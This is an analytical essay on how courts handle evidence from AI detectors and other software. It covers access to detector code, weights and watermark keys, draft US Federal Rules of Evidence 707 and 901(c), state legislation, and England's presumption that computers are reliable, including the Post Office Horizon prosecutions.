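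Commercial secrecy protects the vendor from competitors, so a court can address most of the risk by denying competitors access. A leaked watermark key could harm people with no connection to the case, and almost anyone could misuse it. The company could switch to a new key, but forgers could still use the old one to fake text that appears to date from before the switch.

Security is a good reason to withhold the key and, in many cases, the weights. It seldom justifies withholding error rates, the version history or a general description of the training data. A forger might learn from the tenant's validation table that the detector is less accurate on recordings from cheap phones, but in that example it flags more of them, which doesn't help him. A list of the fakes a detector misses is more sensitive, and a judge could reasonably restrict it to the experts.

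An opponent can test a watermark detector without its key. Her expert could mix the disputed article with 200 others of known origin, remove anything that identifies them, and have the company score the whole set. The company could also mark which words in the disputed article counted as "green", so the expert could recalculate the score. That would reveal a small part of the green list, and if the list is fixed, as Unigram's is, disclosures from many cases could eventually reveal most of it.

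### How a court can arrange access

Protective orders are the most familiar way to arrange access, and they have already let outside experts examine some detection software. Criminal Legal News reports that in 2015 a court in Washington State let two software engineers review the Alcotest 9510's code for the defence, after Draeger had claimed it as a trade secret. The firmware may differ between states, so the review could not have settled the *Cunningham* dispute in New Jersey.

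A protective order needs to suit the software being tested. Zeidman (2026), in *Outdated Protective Orders are Impeding Software Code Analysis*, complains that parties with poor arguments in copyright and trade-secret cases exploit outdated orders to gain an unfair advantage. He works as an expert witness, so he benefits from easier access, but the problem he describes would be worse with a trained detector. An offline laptop that displays code doesn't help an expert who needs to run thousands of recordings through a large model. Even for TrueAllele, the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Clinic Files Brief for Upturn on Probabilistic Genotyping* (2020) noted that testing the code would require the many other pieces of software it depends on.

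A protective order can also keep too much secret. ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice* cites a 1992 National Academies warning that protective orders should not cover the scientific information used in a case, which "should be open to widespread scientific scrutiny". An order in the tenant's case could protect the weights while letting her expert publish the error rate for cheap phones. Otherwise the next person with a cheap phone would have to pay for the same experiment, as happened when findings about New York's DNA tool were kept secret.

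Inspection at the vendor's premises reduces the risk of a leak but lets the vendor's staff watch what the expert looks for. It suits a short question about code better than a long series of tests. A court-appointed expert is more useful when the secret is a watermark key, because only one more person has to see it. But the parties must then trust someone whose work they cannot fully check, and *Gissantaner* showed that even the choice of a neutral expert can cause a dispute.

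For most trained detectors, a testing service open to both sides seems the best starting point. Each side would submit samples and receive raw scores from a fixed copy of the version used in the case, while the code and weights stayed secret. Khan mentions a related proposal, in which the developer runs tests designed by the defence. A neutral laboratory would be preferable, because a developer running the tests could learn what the defence suspects. Khan also mentions depositing code with a third party, as some states do for voting technology. Vendors could deposit weights too, so that an update would not erase the version a court needs to test.

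A federal appeals court accepted tests in place of records in *United States v. Liebert* (1975), which *Machine Testimony* describes. A man accused of tax offences wanted the lists of people whom the tax authority's computer had previously reported for not filing returns. The court refused, partly because his expert could examine the authority's data-processing system before trial. A testing service would not find every rare fault, so a strange result should still entitle a party's expert to look at the relevant code.

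If the vendor refuses all useful access, the judge can exclude the result. Fox News' *Closed-Source Alcohol Testers Challenged in Court* reports that a Florida county judge threw out Timothy Muldowny's breath test after the maker of the Intoxilyzer refused to reveal its source code, and that an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2004. It is reasonable for the party relying on the result to bear this loss, even if it has no control over the vendor, because it chose the product and its opponent had no say. Exclusion is harder to justify if the vendor allows thorough testing and withholds only a key.

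### Licence terms and disclosure laws

A vendor can use its licence to prevent testing without going to court. The terms may forbid customers to reverse-engineer the product, use it for benchmarking or publish the results. They may also reserve the software for police, so that a defence expert cannot buy it. Even ordinary usage limits can restrict testing, as when Ali could run only 400 of his 4,000 pictures through Hive's detector.

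The landlord's lawyer could therefore present a result from a detector that the tenant's expert may not lawfully test. A judge could make the landlord get the vendor's written permission before relying on the result. The permission should let the expert run automated tests and report the results in court without losing her account or being sued.

The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, a proposed federal law, would have dealt with this directly. Under U.S. Congress' *Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2024* (2024), the result of forensic software would be admissible in a criminal case only if its developers and users waived all legal claims against the defence for analysing or testing it. The bill would also have:

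- abolished the trade-secret privilege for relevant evidence in federal criminal proceedings;
- given defendants the source code and a working copy of the version used, as well as earlier versions and relevant files and data;
- required a report listing recent changes, known bugs and what the developer did about them;
- set up a testing programme at NIST, with realistic samples that included incomplete and contaminated ones, and published results.

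The bill's definition of forensic software includes machine learning, so it would cover many trained detectors. The bill does not mention weights, but a working copy of the software would normally contain them. This helps with testing, but a working copy of a watermark detector might also contain the key, which would be a security risk. The bill leaves the ordinary rules of criminal procedure in place, so a judge could still issue a protective order.

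The bill would require developers to submit their software to NIST and have it retested after any material change, but it sets no minimum score. A program could perform badly and still meet this requirement, and the judge would have to decide how to treat the results. The bill also covers only criminal cases, so it would not help the tenant or the writer.

Representatives Mark Takano and Dwight Evans introduced this version of the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act in February 2024. They had reintroduced an earlier version in 2021 (Rep. Mark Takano, *Reps. Takano and Evans Reintroduce the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act*, 2021). The 2024 bill went to the House Judiciary and Science committees the same day it was introduced, made no further progress, and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks selected federal AI bills, listed only one as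 enacted by 3 August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images published without consent.

A Florida statute entitled drivers who took a breath test to "full information" about it on request. Stanford CIS (2005) describes a ruling that this information included the Intoxilyzer's source code, because "the software is an integral part of the intoxilyzer". The court extended *Muldowny*, which it read as covering manuals and schematics, and rejected the manufacturer's claim of privilege. The legislature later amended the statute to exclude the instrument's manuals, schematics and software. A legislature that wanted to let parties challenge trained detectors would do better to explicitly grant them the validation results and the right to run tests than to rely on a phrase as general as "full information".

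California's 2026 transparency law requires free verification tools that anyone can run samples through, but it gives the tenant no right to test the detector that flagged her recording.

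## Rules for machine evidence: the American drafts and the British presumption

Suppose the landlord's lawyer in the last example never calls an expert. Instead, his assistant uploads the tenant's recording to the detector, prints the score of 0.86 and reads it to the court. Rule 702, the federal test for expert testimony, may not apply, because the assistant is not testifying as an expert. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 to close this gap. The responsible committee rewrote the draft in May 2026 but did not recommend adopting it.

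### The two versions of Rule 707

The first version covered "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. If such evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person, the proponent had to meet the requirements of Rule 702. The law firm Proskauer describes the committee's example of an AI diagnostic report offered in a malpractice case to show that a doctor missed a diagnosis. A medical expert who gave that opinion in court would have to show that it rested on reliable methods, and the committee saw no reason to admit a program's conclusion more easily.

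Furman sets out the redraft, which differs from the published text in several ways:

| | Published in August 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | "Machine-generated" evidence | Products of artificial intelligence |
| Exempts | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that judges may accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |
| Reliability test | A cross-reference to Rule 702 | The same four requirements, written out |
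| Expert | Not required | Ordinarily required to establish admissibility |
| Notice to the other side | Only discussed in the committee's note | Required by the rule |

The committee's drafter, law professor Daniel Capra, gave members three options on experts. One always required an expert to establish reliability, and another also required the expert to appear at trial. Members preferred the third, which in "exceptional circumstances" lets the judge accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate.

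Andrea Roth, who advised the committee, assumed that this wording would let a proponent supply the expert's views in an affidavit. A jury might then see a detector's score without a witness who could explain it. The draft note acknowledges that the lack of cross-examination is a concern, and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume a result is reliable just because a machine produced it. The tenant's jurors need to be told about cheap phones specifically, so a general warning would do little for the tenant.

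The redraft takes its definition of AI from a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. The change makes clear that faxes, emails and plain copies of a phone's contents fall outside the rule. The redraft is less clear about software like the Alcotest's firmware, which follows rules that programmers wrote and may not count as AI. Faults in such software can be just as hard for opponents to discover as faults in AI.

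Roth had suggested covering "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. That wording seems better, because a judge can usually tell whether a program drew a conclusion without deciding whether it is AI. Roth and Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, illustrated the distinction with Cellebrite, a tool for extracting data from phones. A mirror copy of a phone may need no expert. But software that then analyses the copy to identify the owner's key contacts is doing work an expert would normally do.

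### What judges would check

The draft note expects judges to consider these points, among others:

- whether the inputs are good enough, including whether the training data represent the population involved in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case;
- what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the result;
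- whether organisations independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether they and the opponent have access to it, for example through research licences;
- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why it works, comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose.

The first two points would help the tenant directly, because they concern the detector's weakness with cheap phones. Cybercheck, which kept no such records, would have had difficulty meeting the third. The point about research licences would put indirect pressure on vendors. The rule could not force a company to grant a licence, but a customer might hesitate to rely on a detector if the company's refusal could get the result excluded.

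The note's advice on systems that nobody can explain is awkward. It tells judges to find in most cases that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable, but the proponent can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and prove, for example with validation studies, that its error rate is low. Few people could fully explain how a large trained detector reached a particular score, so this exception might apply more often than the general advice. Much would then depend on how strictly judges read "sufficiently similar" circumstances. The landlord's detector might pass if judged on its average error rate but fail if judged on its results for cheap phones.

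The redraft would also clear up the confusion between accuracy and authenticity. A certificate under Rule 902(13) would not be enough to admit AI output equivalent to expert testimony. Output that passed Rule 707 would automatically satisfy the authentication rule's requirement of an "accurate result", but not the other way round.

### The objections

The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Several of the five witnesses at the first hearing had concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026).

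Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates for free-market causes, pointed out that the term, read literally, covers a computer printout. The redraft mostly resolves this problem. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, still objected in May that many tools used in court combine AI with other technology and that the new definition differed from the one her department uses.

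The Justice Department also considered the rule premature. According to Proskauer, it cast the only vote against publishing the draft in May 2025. A year later, Shapiro still called AI evidence offered without an expert an anticipatory problem. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association replied that such evidence was already being offered, especially in criminal cases, and Owens told the committee that federal defenders were seeing it too. Not all defence lawyers wanted the rule, however. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers asked the committee to pause because the technology was changing so quickly (NACDL, 2026).

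Counting reported cases will not settle this disagreement, because the court usually issues no written ruling when a lawyer offers a program's conclusion through a police officer and nobody objects. The defenders are more likely than the committee to see such cases, but they also have an interest in stricter rules for prosecutors.

In a related objection, Shapiro argued that judges don't need the rule because they can already insist on an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. Roth countered that a judge is equally free to admit an analytical conclusion through an ordinary witness without testing its reliability. Roth's argument is stronger, because the tenant cannot rely on a protection that depends on whether her judge thinks to use it.

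Some critics feared instead that the rule would invite lawyers to replace experts with software. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the text would encourage unreliable evidence. Law360 quoted Roth's reply that "the status quo already allows this". That is true, but the first version set out a route to admission without an expert, which lawyers might have taken as approval. The redraft removes most of the incentive to rely on the printout, because a party must provide an expert anyway. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed Rule 707, reasoning that AI outputs often function like expert testimony and should meet the same standard.

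A more technical criticism concerned the link to Rule 702. Testimony in a hearing packet from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) urged the committee to write separate standards for machines, instead of making readers translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses". Capra replied that an expert who relied on AI would then face two different tests for one opinion. Keeping a single test seems worth some awkward vocabulary, particularly since the note explains much of how that vocabulary applies to machines. But the note is only guidance, and a judge could apply the text of the rule without considering the note's questions about training data.

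### Bellin's alternative: treat AI output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, agrees that there is a gap but would close it by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, making them inadmissible unless an exception applied. In the abstract of his article, given in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he writes that no rule now squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would generally keep it out.

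The main attraction of this proposal is that the output would be excluded unless the party offering it found an exception, and nobody would need to decide whether it resembled expert testimony. Judges also apply the hearsay rule every day. However, the committee doubts that the rule fits, because the usual answer to hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker in court, which is impossible with a program.

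The exceptions would be a problem too. Many exist because people are less likely to lie or forget in certain situations, such as when a business makes routine records. A detection company could produce and store every score in the ordinary course of business, and the scores could still be wrong a fifth of the time. Judges may exclude business records that appear untrustworthy, and a catch-all exception requires them to consider trustworthiness directly. To apply either test to a detector, they would need much the same information about validation and error rates as under Rule 707, so Bellin's approach would mainly change who gets the benefit of the doubt.

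### A disputed recording under draft Rule 901(c)

Rule 707 concerns output that everyone knows came from AI, while a separate draft, Rule 901(c), concerns items that one side suspects are AI fabrications. At present the tenant can get her recording before the jury by testifying that she made it. Rule 901(c) would raise the standard for admitting it if the landlord had some evidence that it is fake.

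At the first step, the landlord, who opposes the recording, must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated it, in whole or in part. Calling it a deepfake is not enough. Furman thought this step might be fairly easy, because a person shown in a video could swear that it was not him. Capra answered that the judge would still have to find such a statement sufficient. If judges generally did, a person shown in a video could pass the first step by lying under oath.

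The draft does not say how to treat a detector's score, so the judge would have to decide whether the score is enough to meet the first step. At the advertised error rates, a flag multiplies the odds of fabrication by 45, so a juror who initially saw a 3 percent chance that the recording was fake could end up believing that it probably was. For cheap phones the multiplier is about 4.3, and the juror would have to start at around 19 percent to reach the same conclusion. A judge who sees only the printout and the advertised rates could easily find the first step met. A judge who has also seen the results for cheap phones might want other evidence, such as signs of editing or a reason to think the tenant had cloned the landlord's voice.

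Draft Rule 707 might not protect the tenant at this stage. Except for the rules on privilege, the evidence rules do not bind judges when they decide whether evidence is admissible. The landlord might therefore use a score to trigger the inquiry even if he could not show it to the jury.

Shapiro asked how anyone could meet the first step if the best deepfakes are undetectable. Capra suggested looking at circumstances, such as the device the file originated on or its place among other files known to be genuine. These clues would often be more informative than a detector, but the landlord would need access to the phone, which the tenant holds.

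If the landlord succeeds, the second step requires the tenant, as the proponent, to persuade the judge that the recording is more likely than not authentic. (One sentence of Furman's report assigns this burden to the "opponent", but the text of the draft and its note both assign it to the proponent.) If the tenant succeeds, the landlord may still argue to the jury that the recording is fake.

Under the draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough at this step, because a witness may mistake a deepfake for a real recording. That reasoning works for a friend who recognises the landlord's voice, but less well for the tenant, who says she stood in the hallway and pressed record. She is either telling the truth or lying, and judges are used to deciding which. She could strengthen her case with the original file, a message she sent about the threat that evening,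 or test recordings made on the same model of phone.

Capra told the committee that the draft would have changed the result in two recent cases. A New York appeals court had excluded a video as a possible deepfake that had not been adequately authenticated, and a dissenting judge complained that the majority was making the proponent disprove fabrication. A federal court in Virginia had found a witness's testimony enough to authenticate a video despite a credible challenge.

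Some committee members argued that no special rule was needed because courts have long dealt with forgeries and knowingly offering a fake is a crime. Furman thought deepfakes were different because they are easy to make, hard to detect and unusually persuasive to jurors. Oddly, because the draft focuses on generative AI, the tenant may have to meet the higher standard if the landlord claims that she cloned his voice, but she need only meet the ordinary one if he claims that she cut and rearranged his real words by hand. Capra was reluctant to cover all fakes because that would unsettle the law on social media posts and other evidence.

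### Who can afford the second step

In *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey moves forensic testimony answers to the top*, Robinson (2026) reports that 42.6 percent of responses put the price of forensic expert testimony above $550 an hour, up from 26.4 percent in the previous survey, that winter. The latest survey had only 47 responses, so the rise may partly reflect who answered. It also did not concern deepfake specialists in particular. Still, 20 hours at $550 would cost $11,000, which could easily exceed the amount in dispute between the tenant and her landlord.

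The draft could make this burden uneven. The landlord might meet the first step with a score from a cheap online detector, and the tenant might then need an expert to meet the second. A wealthy party could use the rule this way to make genuine recordings too expensive to rely on. The Justice Department similarly worried that defendants would raise deepfake claims and force prosecutors to retain experts routinely.

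The person making the challenge can also bear the cost. Someone whose voice really has been cloned may have to pay an expert to find the evidence for the first step, while the forger needs to spend almost nothing. Neither draft provides money for experts. Judges could reduce the cost in both situations by looking at the original file and its history before hearing arguments about detectors.

### Where the federal drafts stand

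The committee recommended neither draft in May 2026. It agreed to discuss Rule 901(c) and the redrafted Rule 707 with technical experts and litigators in October. It is keeping Rule 901(c) as a working text in case courts need it, because few federal judges had reported deepfake disputes. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the October event as a symposium on whether the two rules are necessary and how to write them.

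Published accounts of that meeting report no vote to adopt, publish or drop either draft. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) covered warnings from OpenAI and Meta about the challenge to courts, and noted that few cases had come up. After public comment, the committee revised Rule 707 and unanimously agreed to keep working on it, although Bellin's abstract treats the rule as not having survived the comments.

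Neither rule could take effect soon. The redrafted Rule 707 would need a second round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it could not take effect for more than three years. Furman told members that Rule 901(c) could not have taken effect before December 2028 even if they had published it that summer. Publishing it a year later would push that back to December 2029. The detectors in use by then may have little in common with today's, which is a good reason for a rule to focus on validation and access rather than describe particular technologies.

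### State rules

A dispute like the tenant's would normally go to a state court, where the federal rules apply only if the state has copied them. Some states have already acted on their own. Louisiana's Act 250 of 2025 requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. This makes the first check the job of the person best placed to ask a client where a file came from. But the act does not give judges a test for detector results, and a lawyer who ran a genuine recording through a bad detector might wrongly decide not to offer the recording.

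Utah's evidence committee had its own drafts of Rules 707 and 901 on its agenda in January 2025, months before the federal draft went out for comment (Utah Courts, 2025). California's legislature passed SB 11 that year, which would have told the state's Judicial Council to study AI's effect on evidence and write any rules that courts needed, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October. Bellin concludes that the states have been unable to agree on a solution.

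### The presumption in England and Wales

Criminal courts in England and Wales, by contrast, presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Once a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the computer was reliable. The presumption grew out of an older one about mechanical instruments, which the High Court applied to a breath-testing machine in *Castle v Cross* (1984).

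Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been operating properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the accuracy of its record. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing the requirement in 1997, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. The requirement could add a lot of formality for little benefit when the evidence came from a working office computer, but its repeal left defendants to find the first sign of a fault, usually in a system that somebody else controlled. Dale Underdahl had the same difficulty in Minnesota when he asked for the breath tester's source code.

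The Post Office's prosecutions of subpostmasters, who ran its branches, show how badly the British presumption can go wrong. From 1999 the Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon reported that many branches held less cash than their recorded transactions implied. Subpostmasters had to make up the shortfalls, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data, and the Post Office itself had brought about 700 of those cases.

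Some of the shortfalls did not exist. One fault, discovered in 2010, could make a branch's accounts appear to balance on the subpostmaster's screen while the central records showed a discrepancy. Post Office and Fujitsu staff met that year, and the meeting notes include a warning that the fault could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. The Post Office did not disclose the fault to Seema Misra, a subpostmaster who was convicted of theft that October and sent to prison while pregnant. Fujitsu staff could also alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

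In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a civil case brought by 555 claimants, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its bugs had caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024.

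The presumption was not the only cause. A prosecutor who withholds known faults can defeat almost any rule, as the Massachusetts laboratory nearly did by withholding its failed calibrations. But the presumption made withholding them more effective, because a court could treat Horizon's figures as correct until the defence found a fault. The American redraft might not have helped, because Horizon was an ordinary accounting program, not AI, and a US prosecutor could probably have offered its figures as business records. Roth's wording, "computer-generated conclusions", would more likely have covered a reported shortfall.

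The Ministry of Justice opened a review of the presumption in January 2025 with a call for evidence, which closed that April without committing the government to a particular reform. The presumption was still in force at the end of 2025. The ministry suggested that any new rule might exclude routine digital material, such as text messages and breathalyser readings. Excluding text messages may well be right, but New Jersey's experience with the Alcotest is a good reason for the rule to cover breathalysers.
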